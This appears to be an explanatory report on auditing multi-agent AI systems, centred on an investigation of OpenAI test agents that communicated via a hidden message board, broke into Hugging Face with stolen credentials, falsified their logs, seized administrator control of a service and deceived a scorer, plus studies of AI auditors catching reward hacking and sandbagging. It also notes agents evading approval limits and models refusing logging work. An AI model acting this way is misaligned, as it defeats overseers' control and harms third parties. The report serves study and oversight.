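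An outside record can expose a false log entry, as a second robot's log can in the aisle example. The investigators had such a record for part of this case. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time. But the investigators had little evidence of what an agent did inside its own sandbox besides that agent's log.

### Reading more than anyone can read

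The investigators had six days and 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

They gave most of the reading to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked as follows:

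1. An agent went through every transcript in search of one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents.
2. It listed the relevant entries and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.
3. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up their context, and wrote a report.
4. The investigators read parts of the reports and checked some of the quotations against the transcripts.

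The investigators ran 12 such searches on the full set. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had little time to use the results of three of the searches. OpenAI raised their usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute at their request. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free.

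The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

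GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and an internal research model powered nearly all the others. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that their analysts lied to them, but doubt they would have noticed if the analysts had. They believe a person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

### Testing an AI auditor

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), Hall and Thompson tested how well five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8, detect misbehaviour in logs that people have already labelled. The logs were METR's transcripts from its own test tasks. With the threshold set so that an auditor wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and around 80 per cent of sandbagging, in which it hides what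 it can do.

Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where it is important to catch almost every case. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and the auditor flags 80 of those 100 along with 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495. The auditor misses 20 transcripts that contain sandbagging, and only about one in seven of its flags is correct.

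The same example shows that estimates of rare behaviour are fragile too. The auditor flags 5.75 per cent of all the transcripts. Someone who knows its error rates can correct for them:

(0.0575 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01

This gives the right answer, 1 per cent. But if the auditor wrongly flags 6 per cent of the innocent transcripts on this task instead of 5, it flags 6.74 per cent of all transcripts, and the same formula gives 2.3 per cent. Measuring something that happens in one run in a hundred therefore requires knowing the auditor's error rates very precisely.

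The test was also easier than the investigation in some ways. Its transcripts came from agents working on separate benchmark tasks, so the auditors did not have to follow a message from one log to another. Many of the sandbagging examples came from models instructed to sabotage their work. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model judges other models from the same company fairly, a question raised by the use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

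Auditors may also find that a model won't do the work. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs in Hall and Thompson's test. At OpenAI, cybersecurity safety filters hindered the investigators until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

### Firm findings and open questions

The audit's conclusions rest on evidence of very different strength:

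| Question | Main evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did agents that should have been isolated communicate? | Messages on the board, matched to actions in transcripts | Yes, beyond reasonable doubt |
| How many joined the attack? | AI classification of all the transcripts | About 700, with an unknown margin of error |
| Why did they join? | Reasoning that AI analysts selected and summarised | Mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks |
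| Did any of them warn a person? | An AI search for such attempts | Three to six briefly considered it, and none is known to have done it |
| Did agents falsify their logs? | False entries in 96 transcripts | Yes, but the full extent is unknown |
| Did they try to deceive people as well as the scorer? | Several AI searches | Rarely, as far as the searches could tell |
| Why did many agents stop at the same moment on 12 July? | The transcripts end | Unknown |

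The agents' motives are harder to establish than their actions. A chain of thought is better evidence of motives than an ordinary log, and the investigators found no sign that agents had altered their chains of thought to fool the scorer. But an AI analyst chose most of the passages the investigators read, and it may have favored dramatic or sympathetic ones.

It is also unclear how much the agents gained from working together. They reached some technical milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, but they never found a general way to trick the scorer during the audit period. By the end of the first day, they could work out the answers to their tasks and could have received full marks by submitting them. They didn't because they held a mistaken belief about the scorer, which new agents then picked up from the board.

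### The alert in June

OpenAI's own timeline shows that its staff had noticed the problem well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. More warnings followed:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run |
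| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI began to stop the tests, and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

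The June alert came two weeks before the attack. The monitoring tool had worked, and the responders had correctly identified the agents and the board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance at the time of the July repairs. The information some employees already had did not reach the people who could halt the tests, so a better log would not have helped.

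The repair also complicated the audit. The agreed period began on 26 June, but on 6 July OpenAI replaced the service with an empty one that didn't show the old messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the change.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

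That claim is hard to judge, because OpenAI designed the system after it knew what had happened. OpenAI also doesn't report how many false alarms the system raises on ordinary runs. At the 5 per cent rate in Hall and Thompson's test, 20,000 harmless runs would produce 1,000 false alarms. Staff who face that many might again decide that a real one can wait.

### Searching months of old logs

After the attack, OpenAI began looking for similar cases in its past training and test runs. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Discovers More AI Agent Containment Breaches During Hacking Probe* reported the first results around the start of August. It quoted Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who studies existential risk, as saying of both OpenAI and Anthropic, "It seems like they weren't even looking." Anthropic had just disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies, and conceded that closer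 real-time monitoring of its logs would probably have caught the problem sooner.

OpenAI's report describes a review of millions of runs, again read by AI models. In September, the company disclosed six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that it also introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. Forlini (2026) explains in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that these were the first reports under a new disclosure framework.

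OpenAI disclosed four more incidents on or shortly before 16 October, bringing the total across the two batches to ten. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

The count of ten is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. It covers only the incidents that OpenAI found and chose to disclose, and it could rise because the company is searching harder. The delay is more informative, because if the logs contained evidence of a critical incident for months before anyone acted on it, keeping them was not enough to protect the people whose data was involved.

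### How independent was the audit?

The investigators worked on terms that OpenAI had to accept. They and the company agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had proposed. The questions did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else for other reasons, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The June alert therefore appears in OpenAI's report without an outside assessment of the decision to let the tests continue.

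The investigators also had limited access. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They relied on the company's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redactions. They could not run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased others. In return, the investigators could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them disclose the removal. They state that it had not, except where the report notes otherwise.

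METR took no payment for the work apart from the computing credits. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this pressure affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

They defend these limits as worth accepting in return for early access. OpenAI gave them access while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and made nine researchers available for questions. Investigators who insisted on complete independence might have received none of this.

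The history of the sample gives some support to both sides. The investigators' test helped show that the 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and OpenAI responded by confirming the result and providing about a thousand more. But the investigators could return only because OpenAI invited them. Without a third invitation, their report would have rested on the 285 transcripts, and they would not have known that agents had successfully falsified their logs.

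## Risk-analysis frameworks and record-keeping law

Expert bodies now advise developers on what to test and record so they can find problems sooner, and European law will require some logs.

### Six ways for a team to fail

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two reports on language-model agents with the Australian government's support. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, cover teams in which one organisation controls every agent. They argue that testing each agent separately isn't enough, because agents that are safe alone may fail together. They describe six failure modes, each with an invented example. The last column here adds what an auditor would need to see:

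| Failure mode | Example | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A forecasting agent reads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. Other agents then order materials, reschedule the factory and book lorries | The chart as well as the forecast |
| Communication failure | A grid agent calls a fragile substation "stable". Another agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout | What each agent took "stable" to mean |
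| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss the same new scheme | The model behind each agent |
| Conformity bias | Agents planning a product launch adopt one teammate's preference for social media | Each agent's opinion before the discussion |
| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders extra games consoles to meet rising demand while another raises the price by 250 per cent, so the consoles don't sell | Both agents' decisions, with times |
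| Mixed motives | A stock agent splits its orders into $9,999 pieces to avoid a cash-flow agent's $10,000 approval limit | The series of orders and each agent's target |

A joint policy could have prevented the console failure, because a planner would have chosen the order and the price together. The substation failure is harder to prevent or audit. The message arrived intact, so even a perfect log of it would show no sign of an error.

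### From simulation to full release

Reid and colleagues recommend testing a team in four stages, each of which could do more harm than the last if something goes wrong:

1. **Simulation:** the agents work on simplified problems in an artificial world. Testers can add agents, cut off communication or include a faulty agent.
2. **Sandbox:** the agents work under realistic constraints but cannot affect anything outside.
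3. **Pilot:** the organisation uses the team for real work on a small scale, with extra safeguards and human supervision.
4. **Full release:** the organisation monitors the team for known failures and gives people ways to report new ones.

If the results of one stage conflict with those of an earlier one, the developer should find out why before continuing. Reid and colleagues also advise retesting after any software update, because even a reworded prompt can change how the agents behave together.

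Because simulations simplify the world, the report suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 2 per cent of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the developer should expect about 10 per cent of real runs to fail. Reid and colleagues recommend larger factors for more complex settings, but the developer has to use judgement to choose the factor.

The rule also does not work if the simulation produces no failures, because five times zero is zero. After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate in the simulation could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A cautious developer would multiply that limit by five and plan for 5 per cent. Reid and colleagues recognise that ordinary simulations can miss rare failures, and recommend trying to provoke them deliberately.

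A successful pilot can be misleading too. The report warns that extra supervision may hide coordination problems until the supervisors step back. Other problems appear only at full scale. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts, so a pilot with a few cars would probably have passed.

### When nobody holds all the logs

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that deal with other companies' agents. It distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations follow a shared agreement, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

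A single organisation can require every agent to log its actions, messages, intermediate results and relevant context. It can also give each running copy of an agent its own identity and name a person who is responsible for it. When several companies take part, each has only its own agents' logs, and nobody may be able to join them together. The report calls this a broken attribution chain and suggests three remedies:

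- an identity system that links every agent to a company that answers for it;
- a shared log that no company can alter unnoticed;
- a signature from each company on the record of its own agents' actions.

A signature commits the company to its account of events, true or false.

Two logs can also match even though one side misunderstood the other. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for delivery on "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July. Both logs contain the same order, so an auditor would need to know how each company defines the fields. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree on these definitions in advance.

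The open internet may have no authority that issues identities to agents. Without one, a log might name an agent that nobody can trace to a company, and an agent that cheats can return under a new name.

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may fail to identify the agent at fault. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but too hard to interpret, or the harm may have come from many reasonable actions with no decisive mistake. They treat the first two as matters of better record-keeping, but that can't be right for the second, where the record is already complete. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, even readers with full traces found the faulty step only about 30 per cent of the time.

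Other official guidance covers parts of the problem. For single agents, Reid and colleagues refer developers to Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners. They also recommend injecting faults, such as delayed replies and corrupted results, at the points where agents hand over work, citing a playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They report that technical standards for agent identity are mature, but that no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents on the open internet.

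### What European law will require

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market even if they are based elsewhere. The logging duties probably wouldn't apply to OpenAI's test agents, because the company was using them only for internal tests.

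The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially;
- helping the provider, which develops the system, to monitor it after release;
- helping the deployer, which uses the system, to monitor its operation.

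The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces on camera to a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Developers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant.

Under *Article 19* of the EU AI Act, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers have the same duty, with a minimum of six months. The Act's original wording sets the same minimum for providers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Under the 2026 amendment, these duties are due to apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

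Specialists interpret Article 12 of the EU AI Act differently, which its general wording allows. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, recommends logging each use of the model and keeping identifiers for its data and training run. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough, because they can miss unclear delegation, oversight failures and uncorrected misunderstandings.

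### Five agents and two companies

Suppose company A develops a team of five recruitment agents. It runs three of them itself, and an employer, company B, runs the other two on its own servers. A vacancy requires two years' experience. One applicant has 12 years' experience but receives a rejection, because agent 3 sends the figure "12" in years and agent 4 reads it as months. To reconstruct this, an auditor would need the following:

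| Agent | Run by | Task | What its log must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Reads applications | The application and the details extracted from it |
| 2 | A | Scores applicants | The details received, the score and the software version |
| 3 | A | Sends results to B | The exact message, with an identifier |
| 4 | B | Checks the vacancy's requirements | The same identifier, the message received and the requirement applied |
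| 5 | B | Sends letters | Agent 4's instruction and the letter |

Agent 3's log shows that it sent "12", and agent 4's shows that it received "12", applied a minimum of 24 and rejected the applicant. Neither entry looks wrong by itself, but the auditor can find the mistake by comparing the application in agent 1's log with the requirement in agent 4's. The message identifier also establishes the order of events across the two companies, as in Lamport's method.

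If the five agents count as one high-risk system, company A must build suitable logging into all of them. Company A then keeps the logs of agents 1 to 3, and company B keeps those of agents 4 and 5. But the logging rules in Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't require the companies to use the same message identifiers or to protect entries against tampering. If each agent counts as a separate system, agent 5 might not be high-risk, because it only sends letters.

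The companies may also keep their logs for different lengths of time. Suppose A keeps its logs for a year, B deletes them after six months, and the applicant complains in the eighth month. The auditor can then see what A sent but not how B's agents interpreted it. Six months may also be too short in general, since OpenAI took months to discover two of its critical incidents.

If an outside supplier runs the language model behind agent 4, the supplier's logs may also fall outside company B's record-keeping duty, which covers only logs that company B controls. The companies can therefore reconstruct the joint course of events only if they log the right details and can obtain each other's records. They would be wise to agree on identifiers, storage periods and access in their contract.

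### The cost of keeping everything

Chen and colleagues' experiments strongly support keeping complete logs, and storing text is fairly cheap. If a team completes 1,000 runs a day and each run produces a million tokens of new text, or about 4 megabytes, six months of logs would take up about 730 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $15 a month.

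Saving every request to the model in full takes a lot of space because each request usually repeats the earlier text. If a run has 100 requests and each adds 10,000 tokens, the requests contain 50.5 million tokens in total. Six months of logs would take up 37 terabytes and cost about $740 a month. The developer can avoid most of this storage by saving each piece of text once and recording which requests included it. Images and video would take up far more space than text.

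Reading the logs is much more expensive than storing them. The investigation at OpenAI used about $300 of computing per transcript. At that rate, using AI to analyze all 183,000 runs from six months would cost about $55 million. Routine checks could be far simpler, but most developers would still have to choose which runs to examine closely.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each human reviewer. When the work exceeds that limit, they recommend slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. They also suggest planting known errors among the items for review to measure how many the reviewers catch.

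The privacy risk is harder to quantify. Complete logs of the recruitment team would contain every applicant's CV, and each extra copy makes a leak more likely. AI tools that summarise logs may add to the risk. Reid and colleagues cite *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, in which models asked to summarise meetings revealed private information about 40 per cent of the time, despite instructions to protect it.

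The report suggests replacing personal details with placeholders and storing the real values separately. If companies A and B used the same placeholder for an applicant, an auditor could follow that person's application through both logs without learning their name. Removing all the text, as in content-free monitoring, would protect privacy better but hide the "12" that caused the rejection.

### Evidence behind the advice

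Both Gradient reports rely mostly on expert judgement. The 2025 report describes a field with no established standards. For the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues combined published research with consultations, and thank ten people for advice on industry practice. They found that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately, so there was little practical experience to draw on.

Experiments support some of the concerns behind the advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which the 2026 report cites, covered more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. This is a good reason not to treat agreement between agents as proof that they are right, but it doesn't show how many failures a developer would prevent by mixing models.

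One of the report's cases suggests that mixing models has limits. In AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that using different models didn't stop the error from spreading, but they believe a record of who created the file, and on what evidence, would have helped. That is plausible, but nobody reran the experiment with such a record.

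The European rules are also untested, because the logging duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, a fall in reported failures could have other causes, such as better models, and better logs might reveal more failures.

Developers could test some of the advice themselves, though advice about rare disasters is far harder to test than advice about everyday mistakes. For example, Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text, so that an empty field prompts a question. A developer could randomly assign runs to use forms or free text and compare the failure rates. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 8 per cent would require about 4,300 runs with each method. Detecting a fall from one failure in 10,000 runs to one in 20,000 with the same probability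 would require about 630,000 runs with each.
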